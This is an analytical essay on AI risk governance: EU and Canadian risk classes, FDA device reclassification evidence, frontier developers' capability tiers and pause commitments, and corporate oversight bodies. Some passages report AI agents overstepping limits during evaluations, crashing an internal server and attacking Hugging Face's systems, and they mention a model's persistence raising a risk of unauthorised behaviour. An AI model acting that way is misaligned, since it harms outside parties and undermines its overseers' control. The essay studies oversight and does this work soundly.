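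The same law added to the prohibited class AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from December 2, 2026. Even if the provider doesn't intend such output, selling a system is illegal if the output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The provider of an image generator can therefore avoid the ban by building effective safeguards, but not by describing the product differently. By contrast, a ranking tool in the high-risk class stays there even if it has excellent protections against bias, although the class obliges all such tools' providers to work on the problem.

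### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's government classifies the automated systems it uses by their score on a points system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the official responsible for a programme to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into production, and to carry out the duties that match the result. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. It reaches private developers only through what the government buys from them.

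The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover matters such as the type of decision, its effects on people's rights and health, whether those effects are reversible, and the data the system uses. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. The final percentage determines the level:

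| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Higher levels require more, including stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

Suppose a project scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, and stays at Level III with 61 mitigation points. One more mitigation point takes it past the 80% mark, which lowers its risk score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves it to Level II. An extra point for something like a better audit trail can reduce the safeguards a department must apply. Still, unlike the EU's high-risk class, the tool rewards safer design, and two people who disagree about a level can find the exact question on which they differ.

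A points system still has the weakness of self-classification, because the department that wants the system answers the questions. When it doesn't know an answer, it is supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for the risk questions it means that ignorance lowers the score. A department that doesn't know how its supplier's algorithm works could get a lower risk level than one that has investigated and found problems.

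*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Canada's employment and transport agencies, its veterans' department and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had used the tool to assess systems. The team at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has kept revising the tool's criteria and scoring since the directive took effect in April 2019. An earlier version had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

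A department can complete the assessment without changing its system as a result. Departments complete it twice, at the start of design and again before production, so comparing the two versions could show which projects became safer in between. But departments only have to publish the final version. Publishing both would take almost no extra work and would give outsiders a before-and-after record, which most oversight lacks.

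### Medical devices that moved down a class

The closest causal evidence on risk classes comes from American medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts device types into three classes. For Class I, which covers low-risk devices, the manufacturer generally only has to register its facility. For Class II, the manufacturer usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which takes ten months and costs $24 million on average. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and formal approval, at an average cost of $75 million. These cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, so they may not be typical of large manufacturers.

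The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared what happened to those types with what happened to similar ones that stayed where they were. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect like this:

effect = (moved types after − moved types before) − (other types after − other types before)

If patents for a reclassified device rose from 8 to 24 a year, while those for comparable devices rose from 8 to 12, the estimated effect would be 12 extra patents a year. Subtracting the second increase from the first removes changes that affected both groups, such as a general boom in medical technology. This works only if patents in the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Rogers found no sign that the trends had been diverging before reclassification, and got broadly similar results with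 three different comparison groups. The timing of reclassification was also hard to predict. For example, the FDA took almost a decade to reclassify one type of soft contact lens.

After the FDA moved 12 device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, patents and new device submissions rose by at least 140%, and later inventors cited the new patents more often. Entry by firms new to the FDA process rose by 600%, but from only 0.1 firms a year per device type, so each type gained about one additional firm every 20 months. The effect on safety was unclear. Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in serious injuries, but the preferred estimate suggested a rise in hospitalisations large enough to matter.

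Moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation. Patents rose by about 62%, though this was not statistically significant against the preferred comparison group. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. The prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by about 32%. Surprisingly, the devices also appear to have become safer. Hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61% to 71%, and patents became about twice as likely to emphasise safety. Deaths seem to have fallen too, but that estimate is much less reliable because deaths averaged only 0.2 a year per device type beforehand.

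Rogers's main explanation is legal liability. In the 1990s, when many of these moves took place, FDA clearance gave Class II manufacturers considerable protection against injury lawsuits. Class I manufacturers had no such protection. Moving a product to Class I therefore removed the review but made it more expensive for firms to sell unsafe products.

Two further results support this explanation. Safety improved more at large firms, which have assets to lose in court, than at small ones, which can go bankrupt instead of paying. Rogers also found no detectable change in safety when the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, after their manufacturers had lost the legal defence. If extra competition or better reporting had caused the earlier improvement, safety should probably have improved in 2015 as well. The comparison is well chosen, though one null result is limited evidence.

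The age of the technology also seems to have mattered. Moving a device down a class was more likely to increase the share of reported problems that were serious if the device type was new and manufacturers were still learning how it could fail. Rogers estimates that this risk disappears after about 30 years on the market for moves from Class III to II and about 63 years for moves from Class II to I, though these ages are rough. With an alternative measure of safety, the relationship for moves to Class I was too weak to distinguish from chance.

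### What the device results imply for AI

Rogers's results make it plausible that a higher risk class can reduce innovation without making products safer. The best evidence is the 2015 episode, in which the FDA removed a review, liability stayed the same and safety didn't measurably change. The 1990s moves to Class I differ because they removed both a weak review and a legal shield. They suggest that an ineffective review can do harm if passing it protects a company from lawsuits, which matters for legislators who want to make compliance with an AI law a defence in court. The Class III evidence supports deregulation less strongly, because 12 device types are too few to rule out a real increase in injuries.

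Liability would probably fill the gap less well for many AI systems than it did for devices. A patient injured by an implant usually knows about the injury and can identify the manufacturer. A job applicant rejected because of a biased ranking may never learn that software was involved. Many AI companies are also small, and Rogers's results suggest that lawsuits discipline small firms least. Rogers proposes compulsory insurance for firms with few assets, so that insurers would charge more for dangerous products. This could work for harms that happen often enough for insurers to price. It would work less well for an unprecedented catastrophe whose damages could exceed even the largest developer's assets.

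The FDA also chose which devices to reclassify after years of evidence about each type, and it tended to choose the less dangerous ones. Rogers's estimates apply to devices selected this way. Under Article 6(3), a company lowers the class of its own product before sale, when there may be no record of how it performs. The device study provides no evidence that this kind of reclassification would be safe. AI products also change quickly, so a hiring tool that has been on the market for ten years may run on a model that is six months old.

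The effect on innovation may be smaller for AI, because most Annex III systems will not need anything like the FDA's approval before sale. If the Commission exercises its power to remove uses from Annex III, researchers could eventually measure the effect by comparing those uses with the ones that remain, as Rogers did with devices. The effect on safety would be harder to measure. The FDA's injury database covers all three classes of device, but the AI Act's reporting rule for serious incidents applies to providers of high-risk systems. If a use left the high-risk class, its providers would no longer have to report incidents under that rule, so reports could fall even if incidents did not.

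## Capability tiers in companies' own safety frameworks

AI developers also sort their own models by danger, but according to what a model can do rather than its intended use. Each capability tier in a developer's safety framework pairs a dangerous ability with a set of safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's work in 2023 and lists twelve developers that have since published such a framework.

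### From a test result to a delay

The basic design is an if-then rule: if a model can do something dangerous, the company must have certain safeguards before using or releasing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly pure example. For biological weapons, it works roughly like this:

1. Staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They then write a threshold. A model is "High" in biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
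2. Testers run automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best software tools they have. The aim is to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of it.
3. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, compares the scores with levels chosen in advance. It can ask for slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials, before judging whether the model has reached the tier.
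4. Engineers add safeguards, and the committee assesses whether they reduce the risk enough.
5. If they don't, the committee recommends better safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The second tier, "Critical", is above High and covers abilities that could create a new kind of threat. At this tier, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards, even if it has no plans to release the model.

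Companies don't test continuously, so a model can become dangerous between tests. Suppose this happens at 100 units of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and the company tests after every fourfold increase. It might test a model at 30 units, find it safe, and not test again until 120. A sixfold buffer would set a warning level at one-sixth of the dangerous level, or about 17 units, so the test at 30 would have triggered a warning. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company used a sixfold buffer in its early testing method but dropped the figure in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature for a precise number. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" for the same purpose but gives no figure.

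### The three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Dangers tested for | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; evading human control |
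| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Internal use | Risk reports cover the riskiest internal models | High requires some safeguards; Critical requires them throughout development | Safeguards on use apply only to high-risk internal uses, and only for the last two dangers |
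| Who can amend it | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. OpenAI's advisers are less independent because the leadership appoints them for one-year terms and can decide without them, although the board can reverse a decision. A review of Google DeepMind's update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement overall, but with a thin new governance section and limited outside accountability.

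The frameworks differ most on internal use. If a Google DeepMind model reached the cyberattack tier, the company would have to protect it from theft, but would need the tier's safeguards against misuse only before an external release. Once an OpenAI model is High in cybersecurity, the company requires protections against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. Anthropic promises to analyse an internal model's risks within 30 days of finding that they significantly exceed those in its public analyses. This gives outsiders some information, but the company may have been using the model for weeks by then.

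Some thresholds depend heavily on the judgement of whoever applies them. One way a model can reach Anthropic's tier for automated research is if the rate of AI progress doubles and it is plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling. If progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81, because two years of growth would fit into one. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported gains above the previous trend but attributed them to causes other than automated research, and so concluded that the model did not reach the tier. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. In July it clarified that the tier would not apply if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research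 without reaching the tier.

A framework also needs staff to run the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

### What companies did when models reached a tier

Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. The protections included classifiers (smaller models that screen conversations for help with such weapons), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who found ways past the classifiers, and tighter security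 against theft of the model. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve these protections.

OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. The company did so without firm evidence that the model had reached the threshold. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations for biological threats, and offered rewards for finding ways around the safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had already set out its plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold.

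Neither company announced a delay, and both released their models with the safeguards already running. The tiers may still have had an effect, because a company that starts work months ahead can change what it builds without moving the launch date. It is harder to know whether the companies would have built the same safeguards anyway. Anthropic considers this kind of "forcing function" one of its policy's past successes, but it is assessing its own policy. Anthropic's new classifiers targeted the weapons named in the tier, not the more common kinds of misuse that tend to cause bad publicity, which is one hint that the tier mattered.

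Better evidence comes from August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for its Astra model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) directly links one new rule to that conclusion. OpenAI already required its new monitoring system for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. This was more than a token measure, because OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

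On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that tier. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. The company released Astra two days after the rating and initially limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. The tier was probably not the only cause of the delay, since OpenAI also paused some training in response to the Hugging Face incident.

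The Critical tier of OpenAI's framework called for a halt to further development. OpenAI instead paused the work that fell short of its new security rules and continued some of the rest. This may have been consistent with the text, because OpenAI had not yet declared Astra Critical and was strengthening its safeguards. But OpenAI decided both when Astra had reached the tier and which safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders had no firm basis for saying that it had broken the rule. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not announce a revision until August 18, and two weeks later it was still judging Astra by the 2025 definition.

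### Mythos and GPT-5.5

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged the two models about equally capable of carrying out a cyberattack, with GPT-5.5 perhaps slightly worse.

In its system card, Anthropic attributes the decision to restrict Mythos largely to the model's cyber abilities, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. According to a footnote, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no tier for cyberattacks, so it could not have required a restriction on those grounds.

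OpenAI's framework does have cyber tiers. They could explain why GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, but not why OpenAI chose a public release over a restricted one. OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February, and none reached Critical before Astra. A High rating requires such safeguards before release and allows a general release once they are in place. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users but allowed some of these requests from vetted users.

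Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI, even though only OpenAI's framework had a cyber tier, which suggests that the frameworks weren't driving these decisions. Anthropic may have lacked safeguards it trusted, seen advantages in appearing careful, or both, and neither reason depends on a capability tier. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the Mythos announcement "incredible marketing", though he was talking about a competitor.

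OpenAI's tier definitions would not have settled the matter either. One way for a model to qualify as Critical is to find unknown flaws of every severity, and build working attacks on them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human guidance. Anthropic's description of Mythos sounds close to this. Whether Mythos would have qualified depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be, and reasonable evaluators could disagree about both.

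Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, argued that neither company should decide. He noted that British government testers had broken an earlier version of the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and could not confirm that the final version worked. Anthropic later adopted an arrangement more like OpenAI's, releasing one new model in two forms. Anthropic says Fable 5 is for general use, with high-risk abilities blocked, and Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners.

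### How the commitments to pause changed

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic kept the commitment when it rewrote much of the policy in October 2024. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now mostly recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

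Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that have reached its tier for automated research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

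If Anthropic and two competitors are about equally advanced and one of the competitors is careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. Yet this is one of the situations in which a pause might matter most. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the option open without committing it to a pause. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest 186-page report.

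OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with safeguards, or a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The first change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's score after OpenAI had added safeguards. The second was more substantial. OpenAI may now reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

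Google DeepMind has no single clause of this kind, but it can consider rivals' models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that releasing its own would add little danger. It may also lower its recommended security level when similar models have weaker security.

All three companies have a point, since withholding dangerous help protects few people if it is already freely available elsewhere. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused alone, they would let the least careful set the pace and lose their own ability to do safety research on the best models. But several companies could each argue correctly that their own release added little to the existing risk, even if the releases together added a great deal. The argument also depends on who assesses the rivals. OpenAI at least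 has to publish its conclusion and keep its safeguards above the rival's, so critics would have something specific to check.

### Rules that companies can rewrite

Companies have good reasons to revise their tiers, because frameworks that could not change after 2023 would have kept three mistakes. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The company later decided that this ability, at the level it had first specified, did not justify stronger safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. It also found that testing every three months left staff too little time to improve the tests. OpenAI stopped judging safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the protected model, a method it came to regard as flawed.

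Some revisions made the frameworks stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and Google DeepMind introduced lower tiers for less severe harms. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 revision, praises the revision's attention to misaligned models during internal use, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

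The main objection is that a rule binds a company only weakly if the company can rewrite it. A company that cared only about its own interests would keep a rule as long as following it was less burdensome than changing it. Changing a voluntary rule might draw some criticism and upset a few employees. Running a set of classifiers may well be less burdensome than that, but a pause of several months almost certainly isn't. One would therefore expect moderately burdensome safeguards to survive and commitments to pause to disappear, which is roughly what happened at Anthropic. OpenAI's treatment of Astra fits less well, because the company accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" without first removing the Critical tier. But weakening the framework just after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems would have been unusually embarrassing.

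Anthropic made two revisions that loosened its safety framework close to when it deployed new models. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. It released Claude Opus 4 under that standard eight days later. On February 24, 2026, it published the version of the framework without the general commitment to pause and gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview.

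These dates don't prove that Anthropic changed the rules to suit the models. Anthropic said it made the first change because the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. A company also learns most about its rules when it is about to apply them, so honest and self-serving revisions would tend to come at the same moments, which makes it very difficult for an outsider to tell them apart.

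Legislation makes the frameworks somewhat more binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and explain any material change. A company that ignored its own tiers could therefore break the law, but it could still weaken them openly, because it writes the framework itself.

Companies could solve part of the problem by keeping the old version of a framework for models they had already begun to test and applying the new one only to later models. Anthropic could then have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but not for Claude Opus 4. However, a company would sometimes have to follow a rule it had good reason to think mistaken, so there would need to be exceptions, preferably approved by someone outside management. Anthropic's trust could approve them, but for now the company only has to consult it about changes to the policy.

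## Who can stop a project

A company that writes its own capability tiers can also decide that a model hasn't reached one, or loosen the tier before it does. The tiers constrain a reluctant management only if someone else can enforce them. That could be a committee, a trust, a regulator or a group of engineers, and their powers differ widely.

### From advice to dismissal

Oversight bodies have roughly five powers over a project:

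| Power | What the company has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Nothing | Google's external council of 2019 |
| Require a written answer | Respond in public and give reasons | Meta's Oversight Board, on policy |
| Delay | Wait for a set period, or until the reviewers are satisfied | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Veto | Drop the plan, or change it until the reviewers agree | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
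| Replace executives | Accept new leaders | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit |

These powers overlap. A delay with no time limit becomes a veto if the reviewers never lift it. A duty to answer in writing can end a project if managers cannot think of an answer they would be willing to publish. The table lists the powers from weakest to strongest in legal force, but the strongest are often the hardest to use. A board whose only power is to dismiss the chief executive would probably let one risky experiment go ahead rather than use it.

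A body's influence also depends on which activities it can stop. Authority over releases doesn't let it stop a dangerous test that is already running. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to an internal evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Incident responders and engineers, not directors, therefore had at least two chances to stop the work before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

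Governments mostly have the weakest power in the table. American officials examined OpenAI's Astra before its release, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said they had asked for no changes. The Next Web (2026) points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the release did not require their approval. The European Commission does not approve general-purpose models before release either. Governments can still stop a product by other means, as when export controls took two Anthropic models off the market in June, but no reviewer had a standing power to do so.

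### What makes a decision binding

A company that sets up an ethics board has five design choices to make:

1. **Responsibilities.** The board might advise managers, oversee development and release, interpret the company's principles, guard against extreme risks, or choose some of the company's directors.
2. **Legal structure.** Employees on an internal board learn more about the company, but managers can dismiss them or close the board. An external board is harder to silence and slower to find things out.
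3. **Membership.** The company has to decide who joins, how they leave, and how much time they give.
4. **Decision-making.** This covers both the voting rules and whether anyone can enforce the result.
5. **Resources.** The board needs money, information and outside expertise.

Voting rules can determine whether a board ever stops a project. If a seven-member board needs five votes to object, three absences are enough to prevent an objection. A board that can meet only when the company calls a meeting will be of little use in an emergency.

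An ethics board's decision legally binds a company if the company has a duty to follow it and the board can enforce that duty in court. A contract can create the duty, but courts usually respond to a broken contract by awarding compensation, not by ordering the company to keep its promise. Compensation depends on what the other side lost, and an ethics board normally loses no money when a company ignores it. A company that expected to earn $500 million from a release might therefore break the contract and pay the small amount a court would award.

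Rights under company law are generally easier to enforce. A company can write an oversight board's powers into its charter or give the board a special class of shares, as Anthropic did for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors. Few companies want to give up this much control, so most oversight boards have to rely on other kinds of pressure, such as publishing their objections or resigning. Employees may leave in sympathy, and shareholders may complain.

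### Google and Axon

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. The council was due to meet four times that year. Employees objected to the appointments of Kay Coles James, president of a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of a drone company. More than 2,000 signed a petition against James. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before its first meeting.

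An advisory council has little influence over a company beyond its reputation, so a bad choice of members can end it. A body with powers in the company's charter might have survived the same dispute. The employees had no formal authority over the council, yet they ended it faster than most oversight bodies have stopped a project.

Axon's ethics board lasted longer and probably achieved more. In 2022, a majority of the board advised against even a limited police trial of taser drones. A few weeks later, Axon announced a plan to put such drones in schools anyway. Board members objected publicly, and within days the chief executive paused the project. Nine members still resigned, because the company had shown that it would bypass them when it chose.

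The board was not solely responsible for the pause, since outsiders also criticized the plan heavily. But Axon had used the board as evidence that police forces could trust its products, and members could take that evidence away by resigning, which outside critics could not do. They could use this leverage only once, because after the resignations Axon had no internal critics left whose departure it needed to fear.

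Delay is the easiest concession for an adviser to win because it usually costs the company least. If an adviser's public resignation would cost a company $20 million in lost sales, the company will accept a two-week delay that costs $5 million to prevent it, but it won't cancel a product worth $500 million. Advisers can also delay a launch by asking a question that nobody can answer yet.

OpenAI's researchers seem to have had this kind of influence in September 2026, when their concerns led the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The article does not suggest that the researchers had a veto.

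### Meta's two kinds of ruling

Meta's Oversight Board reviews posts on Facebook and Instagram, not AI models under development, but it allows an unusually direct comparison between binding and advisory power. The same members exercise both kinds of power over the same company, often in the same case. Meta must follow their rulings on whether a post stays up, but it only has to respond publicly to their recommendations about its policies.

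The board issued its first five rulings in January 2021 and overturned the company's decision in four. Facebook, as Meta was then called, complied with all four. It had already restored one of the posts, a breast cancer awareness image, after the board chose to hear the case. Facebook counted 17 policy recommendations in the rulings. It committed to act on 11, said it was still assessing five, and rejected one.

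The board made another 19 recommendations that May with its decision on Donald Trump's suspension. Facebook promised to carry out 15 fully and one in part, was still assessing two, and rejected one. Across the two sets, it accepted 27 of 36, or 75%, at least in part. These figures are based on what the company said it would do, so the share it carried out may be lower.

The difference between Meta's record on binding decisions (four out of four) and on policy recommendations (27 out of 36) doesn't show how much the binding power achieved, because Meta gave the board that power over the decisions that were easiest to carry out. Restoring a post takes Meta almost no effort, while a policy recommendation may require new software or new rules for billions of users.

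In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. Losing a head of government as a user was a much larger matter for Meta than removing one video, and Hun Sen had already said he was moving to Telegram, a rival service.

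An AI developer could divide power in a similar way, letting a committee block individual features but only advise on training. The company would comply with every block, but the committee would have very little influence on what the company built.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The clearest failure of a strong formal power occurred at OpenAI. The board of its nonprofit had full legal control and removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts that he returned five days later, after employees protested. Board member Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year.

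More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman then left the board.

OpenAI's board had legal authority over the company but not over the people, money and computing power the company needed. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, they might have kept OpenAI's name and its existing models while their staff built the next ones at a company with no nonprofit board.

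A veto reduces risk only if:

*q* × *r*₂ < *r*₁

Here *r*₁ is the risk if the project goes ahead under the veto holder's supervision, *q* is the chance that it restarts elsewhere after a veto, and *r*₂ is the risk if it does. Suppose the supervised project has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and an unsupervised version would have a 15% chance. If staff are 90% likely to rebuild it elsewhere, a veto leaves a risk of 13.5%, which is higher than if the project had continued. If they are only 20% likely to rebuild it, a veto lowers the risk to 3%. Even a very cautious board might therefore hold back from using its veto when staff, investors or partners can easily move. Managers who understand this have less reason to fear the veto.

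Altman's removal from OpenAI is an imperfect test of a board's power to stop a project. The directors removed a popular leader rather than blocking a particular model, and they gave the public and their own staff few details beyond accusing him of not being consistently candid with them. Employees who would leave over the firing of a chief executive might accept a two-month delay to a model, especially if the board could show them a worrying test result.

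OpenAI's board probably had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, an expert witness, Schizer, testified that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, as Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the allegations would be proved, and they came from a competitor's lawyer.

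### The committee that can halt OpenAI's releases

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its four leaders, and it could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). That September, Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay launches, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024).

The company's agreements with the attorneys general in October 2025 made those powers harder to remove. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms the committee's power to halt releases that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit, and also contains these terms:

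- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract with the commercial company gives it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- Its chair, who has to stay off the commercial company's board, can attend all of that board's meetings and those of its committees.
- On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
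- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

The approval right is contractual and might be weak on its own. But the nonprofit also holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the commercial company's directors, so it could in principle replace any who ignored the committee. Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. On paper, this arrangement is stronger than anything Google, Axon or Meta gave its board.

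The power to remove directors is weaker in practice because the two boards are nearly the same. According to Delaware News, the Delaware agreement gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. OpenAI met the requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a specialist in AI alignment. He also joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit now calls itself. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the agreements, notes that this leaves nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors on both boards. If the company's board defied the committee, most of the nonprofit's directors would therefore have to remove themselves from the company's board to enforce the committee's decision.

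The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice. He said its requests for more information before a final review had also caused delays "many other times", and that it had met no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a standing body has slowed a leading developer's releases. He gave it under oath, though he has an interest in showing that his committee works. Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but noted the lack of detail about when and why the committee acted. Without knowing which models the committee delayed or for how long, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed anything besides the release date. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respected the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays they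 didn't much mind.

Several of the best-known slowdowns at OpenAI seem to have come from management. In August 2026, the company slowed work on Astra under its own framework and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter security requirements, and restarted one of them on August 28. The committee may have influenced these decisions privately, but the accounts do not attribute the decisions to it.

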